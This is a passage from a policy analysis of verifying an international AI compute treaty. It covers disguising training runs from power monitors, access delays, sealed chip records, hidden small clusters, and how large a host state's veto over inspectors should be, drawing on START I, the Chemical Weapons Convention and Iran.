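They also tried eight disguises. Only one worked, hiding training in up to 73% of the five-minute readings. Over a whole day, the software still caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with this disguise also took roughly two to four times as much compute.

These results make a monitored closed room plausible, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and the main training run in their simulation used nine-tenths of the power available for AI work. A small run in a large building would be harder to detect, so the meter should be on the closed room's own supply and not only on the site's. The meter would be of little use if the host had declared that the room was for permitted training, or for other work with a similar pattern of power use.

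### Hiding information and closing at certain times

If a host hides a type of information, such as its code, inspectors can still select any server, but each check is weaker. Suppose they must rely on outside measurements and recognise undeclared work only half the time. Their chance of finding any drops from 95% to 78%, and they can restore it by making about 150 checks instead of 75. This works only if the misses are random. A disguise that hides the work on one server may hide it on all of them, and more checks won't help. The inspectors would then need a different kind of evidence, such as records or a re-run of declared work.

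Closing a site to inspectors only at certain times can still allow a banned training run. A host might ask for no inspections at night because few staff are on duty. With 10,000 H100s, it could train for eight hours a night and pass the ban threshold on the fourth night. Mauricio Baker recommends in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that inspections often take place at random times and with little notice. If a host has a good reason to keep inspectors out at night, the power and network monitors should keep running.

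Hiding information is usually the easiest of these restrictions to accept, because inspectors can often get the same answer in another way. A closed room is acceptable if the parties agree on it beforehand and monitor its boundary, and closed hours are acceptable if recording continues during them. Any of these restrictions can defeat the check if the host can impose it after learning of an inspection.

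### What the host could finish during a delay

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, which uses short numbers to save time. If it achieves half of that in practice, it delivers about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Scher and colleagues count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so the host's 8-bit operations count in full.

Ten thousand H100s would therefore reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. In 24 days, the time the 2015 Iran deal allowed for settling a dispute over access, they would reach about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the threshold.

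NVIDIA lists its newer Rubin chip at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for 8-bit training, almost nine times the H100's figure. The largest AI data centre by computing power in late November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimated at 1.112 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put Huawei's Horinger site in China at 81,000. The following illustration assumes that all the chips work on one run at half their maximum speed.

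| Computing power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Reached in 24 hours | Reached in 24 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 0.9 times the threshold | 20 times |
| 10,000 Rubin chips | 3 hours | 8 times | 180 times |
| Huawei Horinger | 3.5 hours | 7 times | 170 times |
| Colossus 2 | 15 minutes | 96 times | 2,300 times |

The figures for whole sites are upper limits. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) points out that a data centre is not necessarily used for a single training run, and a run across a million chips might well achieve less than half their maximum speed. But a host would not need the whole site, since one-hundredth of Colossus 2 could reach the threshold in about 25 hours.

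The MIRI draft's 24-hour limit for challenge inspections is therefore just short enough to catch 10,000 H100s before they reach the threshold, and only if the run starts when the inspectors request access. It is far too long for the other three. The draft's compute limit for further training of existing models is a tenth of the threshold, so even the H100s would exceed it in under three hours.

Over time, a host will also be able to do more computing within any fixed deadline. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If this continues, by the middle of 2027 the largest site will be able to do about twice as much computing in the same amount of time.

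An inspector who must travel to the site can't stop a training run that takes 15 minutes. An inspection can at best detect the run afterwards, if enough evidence remains. Prior approval of training runs, or equipment that continuously monitors the chips, might prevent such a run.

### What evidence survives a delay

A host can stop a program in seconds, so inspectors who come to see what the chips are running may find nothing wrong if the host has had an hour's warning. Waiting another 23 days would hardly reduce their chance of catching a violation.

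Sealed records, by contrast, show what the chips did before the host knew about the inspection. In Shavit's scheme, each chip would save a fingerprint of the model about once every ten days, at random moments, so the host could not swap in a permitted model just beforehand. Suppose the 500 servers in the earlier example train a model to twice the ban threshold, which takes about six days. Fingerprints from the first half would not prove a violation, because the host could still have stopped before the threshold. By the end of the run, about 90% of the 500 servers would hold at least one fingerprint from the second half. If inspectors examined all eight chips in each of 75 random servers, they would have about a 94% chance of finding such a fingerprint. A delay of 24 days would not reduce that chance, provided the host could not alter the fingerprints or remove the chips.

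That condition is hard to meet, because the chips would need special security features that many chips already in use lack. Shavit also expects that some chips would have to be exempt, because nobody has a reliable way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. A host could use the exempt chips for a forbidden run.

Records must also continue during the delay, or the host can use the gap to hide a run. The gap inspectors can accept depends on the chips. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 278,000 chip-hours on H100s, so inspectors could leave almost 4% of a month's work by 10,000 chips unexplained and still rule out such a run. With Rubin chips they could leave only about 0.4% unexplained, and at Colossus 2 only about 0.03% of the site's capacity. Real accounts are much less exact than that, so at the largest sites inspectors would have to check how smaller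 groups of chips are connected and what each group ran.

Chips take longer to remove than data. Epoch AI lists 302,400 chips at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and hiding 4% of them would mean removing about 12,000. That would take many people and vehicles, and officials watching the exits, as the MIRI draft allows, might well notice. A chip count can therefore remain reliable after a day's delay if officials watch the exits, but it becomes much less reliable without them.

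Inspectors could also track some chips remotely. Avellar and Grunewald describe a test that measures how long a chip takes to respond to trusted servers at known locations. A chip that had been moved abroad would respond too slowly. The test doesn't require site visits, so it could continue during a dispute over access. It would be less useful for detecting a move to a nearby building, and it reveals little about chips in transit or in storage.

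Sealed records make a delay in access less useful for hiding a violation, but even perfect records cannot undo the harm from one. By the time inspectors read them, the host may already have finished the model and copied its weights elsewhere. If the model is valuable enough, the host may be willing to be caught.

### Which limits each task can bear

The usual forms of managed access would affect the inspection tasks differently.

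| Task | Escorts | Covered screens | Fixed routes | Host staff following inspectors' instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Acceptable | Acceptable, except for the result of an identity test | Acceptable if the route passes every rack | Acceptable if inspectors pick the server and watch |
| Checking connections | Acceptable | Acceptable if network settings stay visible | Acceptable only if inspectors can follow each cable to both ends | Acceptable if inspectors pick the cable and watch |
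| Reading records | Acceptable | Acceptable, apart from the agreed entries | Irrelevant | Acceptable if staff can't choose or change the entries |
| Re-running declared work | Acceptable | Acceptable, apart from the result | Irrelevant | Acceptable for delivering records, but not for running the test |

Inspectors can accept the most restrictions when they are only counting chips, because they don't need to know what the chips are doing. They can name a random sample by serial number and let the host's staff open the racks. A host that wants no visitors could use Shavit's alternative and send the chosen chips to a neutral site, after removing any storage that holds secrets. Letting staff film the count is riskier, because a host could use AI to fake the video, as Avellar and Grunewald warn. Inspectors on a fixed route would not find undeclared rooms, because the host would plan the route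 to avoid them.

When inspectors check how chips are connected, the host can cover the servers but must leave the cables visible, much as Brazil covered its centrifuges but not the pipes. Inspectors could also ask staff to unplug a particular cable, then check whether the two groups of chips it linked can still communicate. If the host can also use a setting to change which chips communicate, inspectors need to see that setting as well as the cable.

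For records, the order of events matters more than physical access. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher divides a training run into short segments and seals a record of each batch. A random number generated after the sealing then decides which segments to check. The researcher can't know in advance which segments need to be genuine, and can delete the others after the draw, which keeps storage needs low. A host could accept this test without showing an inspector most of its records. But a host that learned the selection before sealing its records could prepare those few segments honestly and invent the rest.

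The host's staff can deliver the sealed records and guard the door for a re-run, but if they also operate the computer, they could falsely report a match.

### False records

Sealing a record proves only that nobody has changed it since. The system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore first confirms that the stored data match their seals, then repeats selected steps in a protected part of a chip to check that the computation was correct. A host that sealed a false record would pass the first test but should fail the second if inspectors chose a false step. The sampling formula applies here too. If 4% of the steps were false, re-running 75 steps chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one, assuming the re-run could tell a false step from a rounding error.

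Power readings can't replace these re-runs. A host might declare a large permitted job, run only part of it, and use the remaining electricity for something else. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that a power meter can't by itself confirm that the declared work took place. Kimpson reports that a verifier who can re-run the declared work can set a much tighter upper bound on how much compute a host could hide. Power meters would therefore be much less useful if the host refused re-runs.

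Mismatches can also have innocent causes. Kimpson notes that an operator may make an honest error or have to depart from its declared plans. If inspectors treated every mismatch as cheating, honest hosts would have another reason to restrict access.

### Small clusters and undeclared sites

The calculations so far assume that the inspectors know where the chips are. But a host could spread a run over many sites or companies, so that each contributes only a small share. Shavit proposes sampling all the owners' chips as if they belonged to one stockpile, which takes far more inspectors. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP. The IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of some 20 million frontier chips in the world now, and the MIRI draft's threshold is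 ten times lower. With those two changes and Shavit's other assumptions, catching such runs would take nearly 4,700 inspectors.

Under the MIRI draft, some clusters would be too small to require registration, so they would not be on any list. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled training across such clusters, connected by ordinary internet links. Two clusters of 16 H100s each could together pass 10²⁴ FLOP within two years, using about $1.6 million of hardware. Larger runs are much harder to hide this way. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 4,700 such clusters and $3.8 billion, partly because many small clusters train less efficiently than one large one.

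Parshall calculated how many random visits would be needed to find such clusters in the United States. A cluster of 16 H100s uses about as much electricity as 20 American households and runs day and night, so it would stand out on its own meter. Parshall therefore considered clusters hidden behind the meters of larger businesses, and estimated that about 235,000 sites could hide one. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 130 clusters. This is fewer than in Rahman's model because Parshall assumed clusters with more memory and faster connections. About 2,650 random visits a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years.

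For 10²⁵ FLOP, with 13 clusters, the number rises to about 24,000 visits a year, close to the roughly 30,000 that the US workplace safety agency makes. For the MIRI draft's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, two clusters would be enough, and the same calculation gives about 91,000 visits a year.

If inspectors chose sites at random for the MIRI draft's 20 challenge inspections a year, they would have about a 2% chance of finding even one of the 130 clusters in two years. They would need a tip or other evidence to choose the right building, so the host state's authorities would probably have to do most of the searching, and the other states would have to trust them. Parshall's method also assumes that the electricity data are genuine. A cheating government could alter its utilities' data unless foreign inspectors had their own meters on the grid.

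A host with enough undeclared chips could give inspectors full access to its declared data centres and still break the agreement. Rahman recommends tracking chips from the factory, tracing payments, protecting whistleblowers and limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters. These measures need little access to declared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals pay less attention to finding capacity outside the control system than to preventing chips from leaving it.

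## How strong a veto should the host of AI computing have?

The host of an AI data centre should be able to reject inspectors it has reason to distrust, but not so many that the inspectorate cannot send a competent team. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China would probably each be both host and inspector. Any veto one of them won would also let the other turn its inspectors away, so each would have to judge a rule both as host and as inspector.

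### Five ways to admit inspectors

An agreement could require the host's consent for each inspector, as the IAEA's model agreement INFCIRC/153 does. This lets the host exclude suspected spies, but also anyone else it doesn't want. The host can also delay inspections without refusing anyone, simply by not replying.

A deadline stops the host from blocking an inspector by not replying. Under the Additional Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspector counts as accepted unless the host objects in time. But the host can still refuse as many people as it likes, so a deadline does not prevent it from keeping experts out.

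The agreement could instead let the host reject a limited number of inspectors without giving a reason, as lawyers in some countries may do with potential jurors. The host would not have to reveal how it knew that somebody was a spy, but it would have to save its objections for the people it feared most. No major arms control agreement is known to have such a rule, so there is no record of how states would use it.

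The two sides could also agree on a list of inspectors in advance and forbid objections once a dispute begins. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only inspectors specially designated for challenge inspections may carry them out. The list of these inspectors must be large enough, and a host may not object to anyone on the team after it learns of the inspection. The host has time to study each name beforehand. But if an intelligence service recruits someone already on the list, the host may find out too late to object.

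If the host has no veto, the inspectorate chooses its own inspectors, as the UN's inspectorates did in Iraq. This stops the host from removing the experts, but leaves it with no protection if a government plants a spy among them.

| Rule | Protection against spies | Can the host remove the experts? | Speed | Likely view in Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent for each inspector | Strong | Yes | Slow; silence blocks | Attractive as host, unattractive as inspector |
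| Acceptance unless the host objects in time | Strong | Yes | Moderate | Acceptable; both follow it for chemical weapons |
| Limited objections without reasons | Moderate | Only up to the limit | Fast | Untested |
| List agreed before any dispute | Strong at first, weaker later | Only while the list is open | Fastest once someone calls an inspection | Acceptable for chemical weapons |
| No veto | Weak | No | Fast | Probably unacceptable |

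An agreement can combine these rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention already combines a deadline with a ban on late objections. Its main gap is that a host can remove any number of experts between inspections. A limit on removals that applied only to specialists would close this gap.

### Iran in 2023 and Iraq in 1997

Iran's removal of enrichment experts in 2023 would have been lawful under either form of unlimited veto. A ration would have stopped it only if the ration was small and counted experts separately from other inspectors. Iran removed about a third of the agency's core group, so a limit of a quarter would have forced it to keep some of them or break the rule. If a closed list allowed removals only for stated causes, such as a crime, it would have protected the experts, because Iran's complaint was about Western governments. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules, Iran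 could still have removed the whole group at 30 days' notice.

Iraq had no veto in 1997 and expelled the American inspectors anyway, though the lack of a veto made it easier for the Security Council to punish Iraqi officials. With an unlimited veto, Iraq could have excluded the Americans legally. A fixed number of objections might also have allowed this, since six would have been enough to remove the Americans who remained at the end, although the UN could then have sent others. If Iraq could have objected to inspectors on a list only before a deadline, the expulsion would have been a breach, as it was under the actual rule.

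### What Washington and Beijing might accept

American law suggests that the United States would not give up its veto. Under the U.S. Code, a president deciding whether to object to a chemical weapons inspector must give great weight to a reasonable belief that the person would endanger the country's "national security or economic well-being". No court can review the objection. An FBI agent must also accompany the inspectors, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Congress would probably want similar powers in an AI agreement, and an engineer from a Chinese AI company could easily count as an economic risk.

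Industry would also press for a strong veto. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets. AI companies have at least as much to lose if their own secrets leak.

Yet the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a much weaker veto in START I, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Under its *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, each side could list up to 400 inspectors, and the other had 20 days to reply. It could object only to people it had expelled before, people with a criminal conviction, and people facing criminal charges on its territory. Either side could later demand the recall of an inspector who broke the inspection rules.

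The START I lists gave each inspector's name, date and place of birth, and passport number, but no profession, so neither side could easily pick out the other's experts. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, by contrast, requires the inspectorate to describe each person's qualifications and experience. An AI inspectorate could keep its inspectors' specialities confidential, though the host could still recognise a well-known engineer.

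START I scores highest for intensity of verification in the comparison by Wan and colleagues, at 58.69 out of 100. Their score doesn't count rules on designation, so it shows only that a weak veto can go together with intensive inspection. Missiles are also an easier case than AI, because an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, whereas an AI specialist may have to read the host's training code.

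START I gave each side a stronger veto over monitors, who stayed at missile factories for long periods, than over visiting inspectors. A side could refuse any monitor it found "unacceptable". Inspectors who lived beside a data centre would have more time to learn its secrets than visitors would, so a stronger veto over resident inspectors might be reasonable if the inspectorate could quickly replace those refused.

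There is less evidence about China's preferences. But China is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it has accepted that a host's silence counts as consent and that a host may not object once an inspection is under way. Those two rules are a realistic starting point for an AI agreement.

### How many specialists can a host refuse?

Suppose that *s* specialists can recognise a disguised training run and that a team needs *m* of them. If objections exclude *x* specialists, *s* − *x* remain, and the inspectorate can fill the team only if

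*x* ≤ *s* − *m*

With 20 specialists and a team that needs six, the limit is 14. A fifteenth objection would leave five people, one too few.

A sensible limit would be much lower. A host that used all 14 objections would leave exactly six people, and so would have chosen the team itself. The sum also assumes that everyone is free to travel, and that nobody has a conflict of interest. With other invented numbers, the limit soon falls:

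| Situation | Specialists available | Specialists needed | Most that objections can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspection, everyone available | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Two inspections at once, and both hosts exclude the same people | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| One inspection, and eight specialists have conflicts of interest | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Two inspections at once, with the same eight conflicts | 12 | 12 | 0 |

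The limit has to cover everyone who can object, combined. In the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, both the host and the state that requested a challenge inspection must approve the inspectors, so they would have to share the 14 objections. The limit must also apply to the number of people excluded at any time, because a host that received 14 new objections every year could exclude all 20 specialists in the second year.

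Negotiators should repeat the calculation for each rare skill. If only three of the 20 inspectors understand a particular Chinese chip, and every team inspecting it needs one of them, the host may exclude no more than two of the three. An overall limit of 14 exclusions would still let it exclude all three. One solution is to let the host reject two specialists without giving reasons and have a neutral panel decide any further objections to specialists.

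### Why there may be few specialists

Inspecting a data centre needs no new technology, but Ansari notes that it takes a lot of labour. Much of that labour is ordinary work, such as counting chips and tracing cables, which an inspectorate could train technicians to do. A host could refuse dozens of these technicians without doing harm. The inspectorate would be short of people who can tell from code or records that a declared job is really something else.

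Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. Scher and colleagues use these figures to argue that states could keep track of the key researchers, but such a small pool also suggests that an inspectorate would struggle to hire them. Inspectors would not need to be quite that senior, since recognising a training run is easier than leading one, but the inspectorate would have to recruit them from the same companies.

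Pay is the obvious obstacle, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that senior AI engineers earn far more than inspectors. Even at $3 million each, the top of the engineers' range, 20 specialists would cost $60 million a year, about the price of 2,000 H100 chips. Governments could afford this if they were willing to pay some inspectors over twenty times as much as others.

Keeping specialists may be harder than hiring them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the OPCW loses experienced people because it limits their service to seven years. Under the same limit, a team of 20 would lose about three specialists a year. AI methods also change every 6 to 24 months, by their estimate, so an engineer who left a laboratory three years ago may not spot a recent trick. Letting inspectors return to industry would keep their knowledge current but also give them a reason to please a future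 employer.

A strict agreement might itself ease the shortage. The MIRI draft would ban much AI research and put many researchers out of work, and an AI inspectorate could hire them. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to give Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work.

Almost every experienced candidate would have a conflict of interest. A former OpenAI engineer who inspected a Chinese laboratory could carry its methods back to a competitor. The same engineer might be too lenient when inspecting OpenAI, especially while holding its shares. Nationality makes this worse, because many of the most experienced engineers are American or Chinese, and either government could pressure its citizens after they came home. The inspectorate could require inspectors to sell their shares and wait two years before joining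 a company they had inspected. But each condition would deter some candidates, and with a smaller pool the inspectorate could accommodate fewer objections from hosts.

The inspectorate should also pay the specialists itself, because inspectors whose income depended on the company or state they were checking would have little reason to report a violation. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* discusses some American proposals that would have AI developers pay private regulators licensed by governments.

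An inspectorate could also manage with fewer specialists by inspecting only the largest clusters, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends, but smaller ones would then go unchecked.

### What should follow a refusal?

The mildest consequence of a veto is that the inspectorate sends someone else. This works if the substitute arrives on time, so the agreement should set a deadline for both sides. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to give every accepted inspector a visa in advance, valid for at least two years, so a replacement can leave at once.

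American law could slow the replacement of an inspector. If the owner of a site refuses a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, the government needs a criminal search warrant, and under the U.S. Code the warrant must identify the inspectors. A judge might have to amend it whenever the team changed. Congress could avoid this for AI inspections by letting a warrant cover everyone on the agreed list of inspectors.

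If a host also refuses the substitute, or exceeds its allowance, the case should go automatically to the agreement's council, so that the head of the inspectorate does not have to decide whether to confront a powerful government. But a referral achieves little if the accused state can block the council's decision, as the United States and China could in the paper's version of the MIRI draft. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, because states rarely accuse a country protected by a great power. The consequences of a refusal could also be automatic, without a vote.

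The council could also presume that a host which keeps refusing is breaking the agreement. This presumption is fair only if the inspectors have offered terms an honest host could accept. The host should be able to rebut it by offering other evidence, such as sealed records or a visit by inspectors from a neutral country.

The MIRI draft would require the chips to be switched off when verification falls short. This puts the most pressure on the host and also removes the danger, since idle chips can't train anything. Ten thousand H100s cost about $300 million. If they last four years, each idle day wastes about $200,000 of that, not counting lost business.

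A rival could abuse this rule by nominating people the host was sure to refuse, such as known intelligence officers, to get the host's chips switched off. The shutdown should therefore apply only after the host has refused acceptable substitutes, and only to chips that the inspectors could not check. Slowing the links between chips, which the MIRI draft also allows, would be a useful step before a full shutdown and would mainly affect training.

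A timetable might look like this:

| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Host refuses an inspector within its allowance | A substitute arrives within 24 hours; cameras and sensors keep recording |
| Cameras or sensors stop recording | Host slows the links between groups of chips at once |
| Host refuses acceptable substitutes | Automatic referral to the council; host slows the links |
| Seven days pass without an inspection or other adequate evidence | Council presumes a violation; host switches off the unchecked chips |

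The 24 hours are safe only while recording continues, because a large site could finish a forbidden run in that time. Somebody also has to confirm that the host has slowed the links or switched off the chips. If the host refuses to let anyone check, or turns off the cameras, other states should assume it hasn't complied.

### How a host could contest abuse

The harsher the consequences, the more an honest host needs a way to complain about its inspectors. Arms control agreements are weak on this. In a comparison of 128 agreements from the Uppsala database, monitoring powers and the burden of compliance rise almost together, while the power to contest a finding lags. The comparison counts clauses, which doesn't show how well a right works in practice. But Iraq had no effective remedy when its complaints about spying turned out to be partly true.

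New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* had rules worth copying. The host's escorts could record a complaint about the inspectors in the inspection report, and the inspection team's leader could add a reply. The inspectors could also complain about the escorts. A host that can record its side of a dispute has less reason to remove an inspector whose findings it dislikes, as Iran did in 2010.

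The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host object to questions it considers irrelevant when inspectors interview staff. If the head of the inspection team insists on a question, the team submits it to the host in writing and may record a refusal to answer. The convention provides only for consultations between the state and the inspectorate's director when inspectors are suspected of abusing their privileges. START I left such disputes to the two governments. Neither treaty gives an independent person the power to decide.

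The MIRI draft has a similar weakness. Article XI of the paper's version lets any state raise a concern, including one about misuse of force under the agreement, and ask the council for a ruling. But the council starts with two members and decides by consensus, so if China complained about an American inspector, the United States could block a ruling against itself.

A standing panel of three would be better, with one member from each side and a third whom both had accepted before any dispute. When a host accused an inspector of spying, a substitute would carry out the inspection, and the panel would rule within, say, seven days. If it upheld the complaint, the objection would not count against the host's allowance, and the government that supplied the inspector would lose a place on the list. If it rejected the complaint, the inspector would return.

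To justify an objection to an inspector, the host would sometimes have to reveal how its intelligence service had identified a spy. It could show the evidence to the panel alone, or use one of the objections it is allowed to make without giving reasons. The need to protect intelligence methods is the main argument for keeping a small allowance of these objections even when a fair panel exists. A host with good evidence it can share also has a reason to share it, because doing so saves its allowance.

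### Closed rooms and rejected equipment

Requiring the host's consent for each visit would be as damaging as giving it an unlimited veto over inspectors. Closed rooms should instead be treated like objections to inspectors. The host would declare the rooms before any dispute, and the agreement would limit their total computing power to an amount that inspectors can safely leave unchecked.

Site owners, as well as the state, may be able to close rooms to inspectors. American law on chemical inspections lets a site's owner refuse consent, even where the government has made a detailed inspection agreement for the site. The government can then apply for a warrant, but for a challenge inspection it must show probable cause, which may be difficult if the suspicion rests on another state's secret intelligence. Most large American data centres belong to companies, so an AI agreement would work better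 if owners consented to inspections in advance, for instance as a condition of buying the chips.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a good model for equipment. Its member states approve a list of devices, and a host may not stop inspectors from bringing them. The host may examine each item at the border and exclude anything that doesn't match its approved description. This gives the host a say when the list is approved and protects inspectors from sudden objections later.

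This rule would need two changes for AI monitoring equipment. The list would have to be updated quickly, because new chips and training methods could make a device useless within a year or two. The host should also be able to take apart randomly chosen units, because a border check wouldn't reveal a hidden function already in the approved design.

Scher and Thiergart describe a trade-off between physical access and technology that could also give a host some choice. The host could admit more inspectors if it distrusted a sensor, or accept more sensors if it distrusted inspectors. If it refused both, it should face the same consequences as a host that refuses every substitute.

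### Can any rule bind a great power?

Sceptics doubt that the wording of a veto matters much when the host is the United States or China. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that a major power can leave an agreement, as the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. It can also protect its allies and itself. Russia blocked tougher action against Syria in the Security Council, and it faced American sanctions but no official OPCW investigation after the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine.

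Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, supports creating such an agency but notes that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about it. Good inspectors can establish the facts, but other governments still have to decide what to do about a state that won't follow the rules.

The MIRI draft tries to make leaving difficult by requiring a state to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, surrender or disable its larger clusters. A great power leaving to build superintelligence would hardly cooperate. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as putting important data centres in third countries or installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres. A state would then lose more by leaving, but a rival could also use the switches in an unrelated crisis,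 so a government that worries about even one foreign engineer is unlikely to accept them.

The best reply to the sceptics is that a clear rule can give other states an early warning even if it can't hold a great power to the agreement. Under an unlimited veto, a refusal could mean that the host fears spies, is angry about something else, or is preparing to cheat, and other governments may argue for months about which. If the host is allowed two objections and has access to a fair panel, a third refusal in defiance of the panel is an open breach. The other side can then suspend its own obligations, tighten export controls or prepare for the agreement to end.

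North Korea's expulsion of inspectors in 2009 gave about a month's warning of a bomb test. The warning might be much shorter with AI. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, but Brundage thinks some dangerous steps in AI could take hours or even seconds, although others might take months. A warning is therefore most useful if the host must admit inspectors before a large training run begins.

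Scher and colleagues set their threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous, so a state that refused inspectors and crossed it might still need a much larger run to build a dangerous one. That margin will shrink because the computing needed for a given level of ability is falling, by two-thirds each year according to a trend they cite. After two years at that rate, a run at the threshold would produce a model that now takes nine times as much computing, and other states would have less time to respond to the same refusal.
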